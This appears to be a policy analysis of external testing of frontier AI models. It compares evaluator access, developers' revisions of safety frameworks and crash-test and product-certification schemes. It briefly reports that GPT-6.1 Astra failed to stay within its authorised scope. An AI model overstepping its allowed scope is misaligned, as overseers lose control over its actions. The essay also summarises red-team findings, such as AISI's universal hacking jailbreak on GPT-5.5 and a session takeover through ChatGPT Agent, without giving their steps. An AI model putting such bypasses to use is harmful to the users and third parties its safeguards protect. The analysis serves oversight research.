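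Leaks could reverse this. Suppose A leads the field and an embedded team adds $40 million to its expected losses from leaks, while B has no methods worth stealing. A's total is then $47.5 million, and B's is still $45 million. A can solve the problem by choosing evaluators who keep secrets well. If that cuts its expected loss from leaks to $5 million, its total falls to $12.5 million.

B might also choose its evaluators carefully, hoping they will be lenient. Both companies would announce that they had invited a trusted partner, and outsiders couldn't tell what each company expected of its partner. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their own.

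METR's history with Anthropic suggests that the company can trust an evaluator that criticizes it. METR publicly found serious problems in Anthropic's reasoning in March and May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it the deepest access in October. But METR agreed with the company's overall conclusions about risk both times, so it is unclear how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that rejected one. SecureBio may provide a better test. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after SecureBio's current review, and doing so would be stronger evidence of trust if that review were harsh.

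What a developer refuses to show a trusted evaluator may be more revealing than what it shares. OpenAI will have vetted Transluce's staff for security and conflicts of interest. The staff will work on OpenAI's equipment, and OpenAI can ask for redactions before they publish. If Transluce reports that OpenAI still refused a request, the company will find it harder to justify the refusal by citing the risk of leaks.

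## Testing without a duty to act on the results

Even an evaluator who works inside the company and has the right to publish can't stop a launch. Access agreements cover what testers may see and say, and most leave the developer free to ignore the findings. METR described its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits, and said there "wasn't any formal expectation" that the tests would inform release decisions.

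### Four links between a finding and a release

Suppose testers discover, a week before launch, that a few hours of work are enough to make a model help with hacking. The developer's agreements and policies determine how, if at all, that finding must affect the release.

External testing often comes with no duty to act on the results. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 refer to "voluntary product improvements", and OpenAI says outside assessments help to "inform responsible deployment decisions", but a developer can consider a finding and still launch. UK AISI says it works with developers to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and to help companies secure their systems. It does not list approving releases as a purpose.

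A stronger agreement would require the developer to reply publicly to the testers' findings, saying what it fixed, what it left alone and why. None of the published terms appears to include this duty, though OpenAI voluntarily explained why it had rejected some recommendations on gpt-oss. Under such an agreement, a developer could still launch a model that helps with hacking, but it would have to defend that decision to customers and officials.

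Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will handle dangerous models, link test results to action in a different way. The developer sets a threshold in advance and promises to add safeguards or hold the model back if it crosses that threshold. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as "High" risk in hacking and biology, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". But OpenAI set the threshold, weighed the evidence and decided what was sufficient, so it also decided how much weight to give external findings.

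Test results are tied most strongly to the release decision when someone other than the developer can veto the release. The executive order of June 2026 says its testing provisions don't authorise compulsory clearance, yet the government behaved that month much as if it had a veto. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). He also phoned Sam Altman to warn him against a public launch without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

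OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government gave feedback on the names of the company's first customers. They also quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who had earlier called the administration's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics objected that the approach had no published criteria and no way to appeal. A developer therefore couldn't know which findings would block a model's release or what fixes would allow it.

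After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic similarly complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The jailbreak that led to the suspension would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to agree on a scoring method before the next dispute.

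### Thresholds that developers can rewrite

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers do this and whether they say so. Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, traced 710 commitments across them, and sorted the commitments into nine categories. One category covers the involvement of third parties, such as external testers, and another covers the action a test result requires.

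Zhu counted a change as material if, for instance, it altered what a commitment covered, who had to act or how firmly the commitment bound the developer. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of the change.

| | Third-party involvement | Consequence of a result | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
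| Material changes | 20 | 60 | 480 |
| Changes in revisions that the developer gave some account of | 17 | 57 | 392 |
| Of these, share the account did not clearly identify | 59% | 53% | 64% |
| Of these, share the account did not mention even in general terms | 41% | 28% | 30% |

Third-party involvement had the fewest changes of any category. That could mean that developers kept their promises about external testers stable, or that they had made few promises to begin with, because the table counts changes and not commitments. Across all categories, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Some of the clearest examples concern testers and the consequences of a result:

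| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording | Did the developer's account mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Pause scaling or "delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fall behind | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | No |
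| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | "pause training" until security is adequate | Delay if needed, but only while it has a significant lead | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026, for high-risk models | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes |

The promises in the last three rows would have done the most to make a developer act on a bad finding. Anthropic's newer wording makes a delay depend on its competitive position, and OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. As a result, the same fault reported in two different years could require different responses from the developer, even though the model was no safer.

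A developer can also weaken its written commitments while giving testers deeper access. OpenAI dropped its promise of government access in April 2025, and in May AISI began some of the deepest safeguard testing that OpenAI had allowed. Dropping the promise left OpenAI free to end that access later without breaking its word.

Zhu's method has weaknesses. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own frameworks were among the texts. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on how openly developers had announced the changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those cases,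 the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%.

The evidence that frameworks have become weaker is firmer than Zhu's evidence that developers conceal this, which depends on what counts as disclosure. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

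### What developers did with the findings

Developers have fixed many faults that nobody could force them to fix. The fastest documented repair followed CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI had given CAISI early access, which helped the team learn how the system worked, but the team attacked the released version. With help from ChatGPT Agent itself, the team found two flaws. It at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it was able to use them to take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about the attack.

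OpenAI responded well to serious flaws, but this was an easy case. The flaws put OpenAI's customers at risk, so ignoring them would have been bad for business. The product was also already on sale, so fixing it couldn't delay its launch.

OpenAI's work with AISI on biological safeguards took longer. AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes, which OpenAI strengthened after each round, and the two met roughly once a week. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. OpenAI said that by the end AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and that developing them set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

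Other outside researchers made 110 attempts to break ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards after attacks by AISI and CAISI, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

These cases show that findings can improve a product even when the developer has no duty to act on them. How often this happens is unclear from them, because most of the accounts come from the developers, which have little reason to publish warnings they ignored.

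### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe

In April 2026, AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking before the model launched, but the repair was harder to check. It took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a whole class of forbidden requests. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

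The model was capable enough for this to matter. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation left out active defences, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do to poorly protected networks than to well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's report. But the version it gave AISI after those updates had a configuration problem, and AISI was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card. OpenAI launched the model anyway. Its internal safety advisory group had judged the safeguards sufficient, and the final version had blocked every serious hacking jailbreak confirmed in separate campaigns with outside testers.

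Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that no developer should decide this alone. It also accepted that the repaired safeguards might work well and that monitoring and account bans added protection. It therefore objected more to OpenAI deciding alone than to the decision itself.

OpenAI had evidence for its decision, but blocking known jailbreaks is easier than resisting new ones, and doesn't show that a model can resist them. AISI had found its jailbreak in six hours, so even a few days of new attempts on a working version would have been informative. At the hypothetical cost of $46 million a week used earlier, a three-day wait would have cost about $20 million. If OpenAI had paid something like that to wait for a retest when it didn't have to, the delay would have been good evidence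 of commitment.

OpenAI also published the sentence that its critics used against it, which a duty to reply would have required it to do. If AISI had held a veto instead, the outcome would have depended on the rule for inconclusive tests. If OpenAI could launch unless AISI proved a danger, it would have benefited from supplying a faulty version, even by accident. If OpenAI had to wait until AISI was satisfied, it would have had a strong reason to get the configuration right, but a slow or understaffed institute could have held up a safe model.

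### The search for a release that testers stopped

No public case clearly shows an external tester's finding cancelling or delaying a release. Several come close:

| Model | What happened | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research advised against releasing an early snapshot | Anthropic released a later version, and nothing published shows that the launch date moved |
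| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak | The model was already on sale |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The government asked for a limited preview before the public launch | Officials appear to have acted on the model's general abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | Press reports attributed the decision to internal tests |

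GPT-5.6 is the strongest candidate. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the preview, and officials tested the model further before agreeing to a wider release. But Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was treating all models of that calibre the same way. This sounds more like a rule for a class of models than a response to testers' findings. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the public launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan, so it may have needed much of the 13-day preview anyway.

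The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The developer's decision to shelve the model shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch over a safety problem, at least when its own staff find the problem and it is already under scrutiny for earlier incidents. It remains unknown whether a developer would do the same based on an outsider's report.

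The lack of a clear case of testers delaying a launch is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Developers seldom announce release dates far ahead, so a developer that received a private warning could delay its launch by two weeks without explaining why.

### Theatre or useful information

A sceptic could conclude that external testing is just for show, because the developer can get credit for inviting experts and still launch on the planned date after they write a critical report. A published report can still embarrass the developer, but if the findings stay private, a company that never meant to act on them can invite testers as easily as one that did.

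A developer's interests often coincide with the public's, and this argument leaves that out. Suppose testers find 20 faults. Sixteen would cost the developer more in lost customers and emergency repairs than they would cost to fix, so it fixes them without any duty to. It might never have found some of them itself. The other four would mostly hurt strangers, such as patients at a hospital that someone attacks using the model. Fixing these would cost the developer more than leaving them, so only a developer that is committed or under some obligation will do it.

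The four unrepaired faults may include the worst ones, so 16 repairs out of 20 can be a poor result. But 16 repairs are better than none, and the developer can no longer claim it didn't know about the rest, which could hurt it in court. Testing without a duty to act on the results is therefore a more reliable way to improve products than to learn what a developer would sacrifice. ChatGPT Agent's flaws are like the 16 repaired faults. Launching GPT-5.5 without AISI's retest is more like leaving the other four unrepaired, because outsiders would bear much of the harm if the safeguards failed.

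### Why a binding rule could keep testers out

Inviting testers would be much riskier for a developer if their findings could block a launch. In the earlier example, access cost Developer A $9 million and the less committed Developer B $40 million, and both granted it when each gained $50 million from doing so. If any damaging finding also blocked the launch for 100 days, at $2 million a day, the delay would cost the developer a further $200 million.

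| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of access without a veto | $9m | $40m |
| Chance of a damaging finding | 10% | 40% |
| Expected cost of a blocked launch | $20m | $80m |
| Total cost with a veto | $29m | $120m |
| Total if testers also block another 15% of launches by mistake | $59m | $150m |

If testers are accurate, A still grants access and B refuses, so observers can tell them apart. But B's model, which is more likely to be dangerous, goes untested, and B doesn't make the repairs it would have made voluntarily after a test. If testers make the assumed number of mistakes, A refuses as well and nobody learns anything. Mistakes are a realistic worry, because even a tester as experienced as METR can't settle on a single time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

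Developers could also keep inviting testers but show them less. OpenAI let AISI see unfinished safeguards and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this help, AISI found some failures a real attacker would have struggled to find. A developer would be reluctant to offer the same help if each failure could count against its launch. One solution would be to keep early testing advisory and attach the veto only to a final test. That test would cover the version customers will get, under conditions a real attacker would face.

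A veto discourages developers from giving testers access only if those who refuse can still launch. Anthropic's promise of earlier access after Fable 5 was suspended supports this, because the government had just shown that it could force a model off the market. Anthropic also called for the government's role in releases to become a "durable, transparent process" under rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. With such rules, a careless company couldn't avoid the veto by refusing tests, but agreeing to one would no longer be much evidence of commitment.

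## What voluntary testing of cars and consumer goods shows

Car makers and manufacturers of household goods have dealt with outside testers for decades, mostly without a legal requirement to take part. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, awards new cars up to five stars for safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers support, grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) certifies irons, switches and thousands of other kinds of goods. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, tests products for its members.

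| | Euro NCAP | IIHS | UL | Consumer Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the product | A member organisation, the maker or a third party | IIHS, mostly by sales | The maker | Consumer Reports |
| Who pays | Whoever nominates the car | IIHS, unless the maker asks for an extra test | The maker | Consumer Reports |
| Can the maker refuse? | No | No | Yes, by not submitting | No |
| What the public sees | Stars and scores | One of four grades for each test | A mark on goods that pass | Ratings |
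| What failure costs | Bad publicity, perhaps sales | Bad publicity, perhaps sales | No mark, and so fewer places to sell | Bad publicity, perhaps sales |

### Euro NCAP and the Rover 100

Before 1997, cars sold in Europe had to pass basic legal crash tests, but nobody published the results, so buyers couldn't compare models. Euro NCAP released its first ratings, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. Four other cars got two, and the top-selling Rover 100 got one. In the Rover, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

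Manufacturers criticised the tests, saying that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), and that no car could earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later. Critics then suggested that a small car could not earn five stars, until the Renault Modus did so in 2004. By Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive was congratulating it on behalf of Europe's car makers, and several companies, including Renault, were using stars in advertisements, according to the European Commission.

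Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* (2017) reports that sales of the Rover 100 collapsed and that Rover withdrew it six months after its Euro NCAP results. But the car was an update of a 1980 model, so Rover may have been about to drop it anyway, and the cars with two stars stayed on the market.

Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car pays for the test, and a manufacturer can't veto someone else's nomination. A manufacturer that says a new version is coming can ask Euro NCAP to test that version instead, but it must take over the cost of the test if waiting would push the result into a later year. If a Euro NCAP member is paying and the manufacturer withholds technical data, the car gets no score for the part of the test that needs the data.

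A manufacturer can get a bad result replaced, but this is expensive because it has to find the cause, change the production line, fix the cars that customers already own and pay for the retest. Euro NCAP then publishes the new result instead of the old one, giving up some openness to get dangerous cars repaired. When a seat latch on the MG 3 failed during testing, MG redesigned the part and took action on cars already sold, according to Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026).

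Testing is still legally voluntary. What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* estimates that about 90% of models get a rating, and that a car could meet the legal minimum with only a one-star performance. Manufacturers now nominate many of their own cars for testing, because an unrated car has to compete with cars advertised with five stars.

### A crash test that car makers hadn't prepared for

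IIHS buys cars from dealers as an ordinary customer would. It tends to choose popular models, though a manufacturer can nominate one, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Crash test* (2017). IIHS can also invent a new test without asking anyone, as it did in 2012.

By then nearly every car earned a good grade in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the serious ones were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a front corner hits a tree, a pole or another car. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, these are so dangerous because the structures that absorb a crash sit mostly in the middle half of the front end. A blow to the corner misses them, and the force goes into the wheel, which can be driven back into the driver's footwell.

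In the new test, a quarter of the car's width hit a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS began with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. It rated the Acura TL and Volvo S60 good, the Infiniti G acceptable, four cars marginal, and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 (Insurance Journal, 2012). The older ratings would have given buyers little reason to expect such differences.

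Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s, according to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*. For more than 20 years it had worked on a danger that no public rating measured. That is better evidence of commitment than a good grade in a test everyone had prepared for, although Volvo had a commercial reason to do the work because it sells cars on its reputation for safety.

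Other manufacturers caught up quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good grade. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that the share of tested cars with a good grade rose from about 10% at the start to virtually all.

### Seven cars with one strong side

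Some of this improvement did not fully extend to the passenger's side, which the grades did not cover. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good grade on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

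The Toyota RAV4 was the one rated poor. Its door came open, and the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into its passenger side than it had into the driver's side. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

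IIHS didn't accuse manufacturers of cheating, because it had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. But they had less reason to improve the passenger's side while nobody graded it. When IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the cars, it found little difference between the sides. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. IIHS started grading the passenger's side in the small-overlap test in 2017, and most vehicles now do well in it.

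Euro NCAP has the same problem. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told reporters that if you "get paid to deliver five stars, you optimise your vehicle to become five stars". Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that Euro NCAP is moving from fixed speeds and angles to ranges, within which its testers can try any speed or angle they find interesting. Manufacturers have to make the car safe across the whole range because they can't know which point the testers will choose.

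### Whether good grades mean fewer injuries

A rating could distinguish perfectly between manufacturers and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers check for this by comparing test results with outcomes in real crashes. The comparison is difficult because cars also differ in weight, age and who drives them.

An early study of Euro NCAP ratings by Lie and Tingvall (2002) looked at collisions between two cars. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer for severe or fatal injuries than cars with two stars or no rating. There was no significant difference for minor injuries, and the ratings were less reliable for individual models than for cars in general.

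A British study, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test*, appears to contradict this. It covered 1,259 cases from 1996 to 2008 in which the crash resembled the test, and found no significant link between ratings and death or serious injury. But its estimates were very imprecise. In one comparison of head protection, drivers in a lower-rated car had 0.6 times the odds of serious injury, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 1.7. That range is consistent with good ratings greatly reducing the risk of serious injury, making no difference or increasing it.

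*Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, which drew on 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden, found that cars had become steadily safer over the years. Newer cars also tend to have better ratings, so a simple comparison would credit the ratings with improvements that had other causes. The same doubt applies to Global NCAP's statement that Euro NCAP has helped save more than 78,000 lives. That figure appears to count all the deaths of car occupants that Europe avoided between 1998 and 2015, whatever prevented them.

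IIHS reports very different benefits for its own tests. Drivers of cars with a good grade in the original side test were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with a poor one. For the original frontal test, the reduction was 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. For the small-overlap test, it was only 12%, after adjusting for the car's type and weight and for who was driving. That figure covers all frontal crashes because the federal data don't identify small-overlap ones, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger. But a manufacturer that redesigns a car for the test may improve other things at the same time, which would make the test look more useful than it is.

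The results for back-seat passengers are less clear. Among the 411 in *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* whose cars had side ratings, 1.9% of those in cars rated good suffered serious or fatal injuries, compared with 8.2% in cars rated acceptable and 1.6% in cars rated poor. With so few people, a handful of crashes could produce that pattern. Overall, the evidence suggests that ratings reflect real differences in safety, but it is clearer for large groups of cars than for a choice between two models.

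### Whether buyers respond

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined whether the 2012 results had increased Volvo sales. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports interviews with 206 of the 314 Volvo dealerships in the United States. Among the 158 that gave figures, sales of the S60 rose from 267 in the week before the results to 376 in the week after, an increase of 41%.

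That increase overstates the test's effect, because sales were weak in the week before the results. At the 156 dealerships with figures for all four weeks, S60 sales were 317 two weeks before the results and rose by only 16% from then to the week after the results. But sales of all Volvos fell by 10% over the same period, so the S60 did better than the rest of the range.

The survey had no rival brand for comparison, but *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* did. Sales of the Subaru Forester rose by 14% in the week after it got a good grade, while those of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell by 2%. The poor rating seems to have had very little effect on Jeep's sales in the short run. Both studies came from IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings matter, and both relied on dealers' reports over a few weeks. Even so, they offer more evidence than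 anyone has published on how an external tester's findings affect an AI developer's sales.

Manufacturers' behaviour is stronger evidence, because they spent money on 97 redesigns. Worrying that competitors will advertise a better grade is enough to make a company act on a bad one, even without proof that bad grades lose customers.

### A mark on almost everything

At UL, by contrast, a manufacturer submits a product, pays for the test and, if the product passes, may put UL's mark on it. UL incorporated in 1901, when fires and shocks made people wary of electricity. Its engineers checked consumer goods for the danger of shock, fire and physical injury, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. They didn't list a flat iron until 1926, when they tested the Steam-O-Matic, which controlled its own temperature. A buyer who saw the mark on an iron that year could tell that it had passed a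 test that other irons hadn't.

UL also helped write the codes that made its mark hard for manufacturers to do without. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, it worked with the fire insurers' national board on building codes, and it contributed to early electrical codes. Make Best Home's *A Testing Laboratory by Any Other Name* says that submitting a product is voluntary but that most electrical codes require UL-listed products where such products exist. Insurers want wiring that doesn't start fires, and many retailers want certification before they stock electrical goods. A manufacturer can legally skip the test for many products, but few people may then be willing to install or sell them.

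SAI Global's *Underwriters Laboratories* puts the number of UL marks at 21 billion a year, on the products of 72,000 manufacturers. Buyers can't tell from the mark which of these products is safest or which manufacturer cared most about safety. This is the pooling outcome in Spence's model, but the mark still keeps many dangerous products out of homes, which matters more to most people than knowing which company is the most conscientious. It also makes products without the mark look suspicious. The public doesn't see how often a product failed before it passed, because a manufacturer can fix it in private and submit it again.

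Consumer Reports obtains the products it tests without involving the manufacturer. It says its staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" pay full price in ordinary shops, and that it accepts no free samples or advertising. This prevents manufacturers from supplying specially prepared products, but it is expensive. The organisation spent more than $2 million on cars in 2024, according to SlashGear's *Here's What The Consumer Reports Auto Tests Consist Of*.

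### How scores stop telling firms apart

Universal testing can avoid pooling. In 2012, all 11 luxury cars went through the same test, which their makers could not refuse, and buyers still learned which cars were better. A simple measure of how informative a set of ratings is to buyers is the chance that two products picked at random have different ratings.

| Products | Ratings | Chance that two differ |
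|---|---|---|
| 7 small cars, Euro NCAP, 1997 | 2 with three stars, 4 with two, 1 with one | 67% |
| 11 luxury cars, IIHS small overlap, 2012 | 2 good, 1 acceptable, 4 marginal, 4 poor | 76% |
| 7 small SUVs, driver's side, 2016 | All good | 0% |
| The same 7 SUVs, passenger's side | 1 good, 3 acceptable, 2 marginal, 1 poor | 81% |
| 166 cars, Euro NCAP, 2023 to 2025 | 118 with five stars, 41 with four, 7 with three | 43% |
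| Goods with the UL mark | All passed | 0% |

The SUVs are the clearest case, because their driver-side grades no longer distinguished one car from another but a passenger-side crash test immediately did. As manufacturers improve, which is what testers want, ratings become less informative, so testers have to keep making the tests harder. Euro NCAP tightened its rules again for 2026. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, when virtually every car earned a good grade and a federal standard required something similar, so the law could maintain the minimum without a voluntary rating.

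### What carries over to AI models

The biggest difference is that a crash tester can buy the car, while an AI tester can't buy a model before its release and has to get access from the developer. Once the model is on sale, a tester can do much the same as a crash tester, and CAISI needed no permission to test DeepSeek's downloadable models.

Euro NCAP faces this difficulty with cars that are about to be launched. It picks these cars from early production, sometimes by choosing at random at the factory, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. The manufacturer has to cooperate, but refusing wouldn't protect it for long, because a member can have the car tested once it is on sale. An AI developer that refuses early access faces a weaker threat. Testers can examine the public product later, but they won't get the raw chain of thought or a version without safeguards, and a dangerous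 model may already have done harm by then.

Crash tests are also much more standardized than tests of AI agents. IIHS can tell every manufacturer the speed, the barrier and the position of the dummy, and another laboratory can repeat the crash. Even so, IIHS warns that its frontal ratings aren't comparable between heavy and light cars. Testers of AI agents have no standard procedure. In an AP report carried by N+, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it made the right booking, so they would miss a huge mistake along the way. If two testers disagree about what counts as success, a public ranking based on their scores could mislead buyers more than it helps them.

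A car also stays much the same after its test, although software is changing that. In 2025, the assisted driving rating of BYD's Atto 3 rose from "Not Recommended" to "Good" after updates and new hardware. Euro NCAP records the software version of each car it tests and publishes it on its website. If it finds prototype parts in a test car, it orders a retest and, for the manufacturer's next two models, doesn't allow the easier car-selection method that makes an early rating possible. AI developers often give testers a checkpoint and then keep changing the model or its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Stating publicly exactly which version was tested would take little effort. It would be harder to agree on a penalty for supplying a version that differs materially from the product, since some changes are fixes that testers asked for.

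Two other rules would need less adapting. Euro NCAP usually lets the sponsor choose the laboratory, but the same brand can't use one laboratory more than three times in a row. This limits how close a brand and a laboratory can become, and AI developers could rotate evaluators in the same way if enough qualified ones existed. IIHS accepts some manufacturers' own crash-test data, but its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) excludes companies without a track record from most of this scheme. IIHS publishes only summary figures and destroys the detailed data after settling the grade, so a manufacturer can keep its engineering secret and still get a public, comparable result.

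Euro NCAP's early record on pedestrians shows the limits of ratings. None of the first seven cars tested protected pedestrians well, and the European Commission later called the industry's response "very poor". Fewer than 7% of the cars tested had reached three stars for pedestrian protection, while five stars for occupant protection had become normal. The Commission expected pedestrian protection to improve only once new legislation came into force. Buyers were presumably more willing to pay for their own safety than for a stranger's. AI developers have a similarly weak commercial reason to fix faults that mostly hurt people other than their customers.

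## Whether granting access still tells developers apart

In 2023 few developers let outsiders test a model before release, so those that did stood out. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had testing agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five as all the major frontier developers in the United States. A month later Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* also counted Meta, citing a New York Times report that Meta was the only major developer not to have volunteered its models. Whether or not Meta is counted, an agreement with CAISI had become normal for a large American developer.

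### How access spread

The practice of giving outside testers access began with promises that were easy to keep. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to look for faults. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), this first version covered only models more powerful overall than any the industry had already released. A company could therefore release a new model without outside tests and still keep its promise, as long as a rival's existing model was at least as powerful. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, but it set up no way to check whether companies complied.

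Access stayed patchy for the next two years. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let AISI test their models before release, despite the pledges at Bletchley Park. The US institute's first agreements, in August 2024, covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety pledges, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its testing. The same year, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external tests of the model covered by the institute's survey.

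Google and xAI signed with CAISI the following May. Meta was still negotiating in June, and officials were emailing it to ask for its models. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company shared the administration's goals and hoped "to sign the agreement soon", according to Engadget.

### The record by developer

An agreement doesn't show which models a developer submitted, when testers got them or whether anyone outside could read the results. The table compares some of the best-known developers on these points, using a recent leading model where there is a public account of an outside test.

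| Developer | Agreement with a government institute | Known outside test | Timing | Did the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | CAISI and AISI | AISI, on GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Yes, 25 days after the rollout began |
| Anthropic (US) | CAISI and AISI | METR, on Claude Opus 5.5 | METR's entry carries the launch date | Yes |
| Google (US) | CAISI; also gives AISI access | AISI, on Gemini 4 Argon | Under way in October 2026 | Not at that point |
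| Microsoft (US) | CAISI and AISI | CAISI has not said which models it tested | Unknown | No |
| xAI (US) | CAISI | CAISI has not said which models it tested | Unknown | No |
| Meta (US) | None by June 2026 | METR, on its most capable internal model | February to March 2026 | Yes, in a report on four companies |
| Mistral (France) | Not among the CAISI agreements NIST has announced | None on METR's list | Unknown | No |
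| DeepSeek (China) | None announced | CAISI and METR, without the company | After release | Yes, both |
| Zhipu AI (China) | None announced | Organisations it would not name | Said it planned more than three weeks before release | No |

CAISI has published more about DeepSeek's models than about Microsoft's or xAI's, even though DeepSeek granted no access, because the American government wanted DeepSeek's faults known. The last column therefore depends heavily on what testers wanted and were free to publish, and only partly on the developer's openness.

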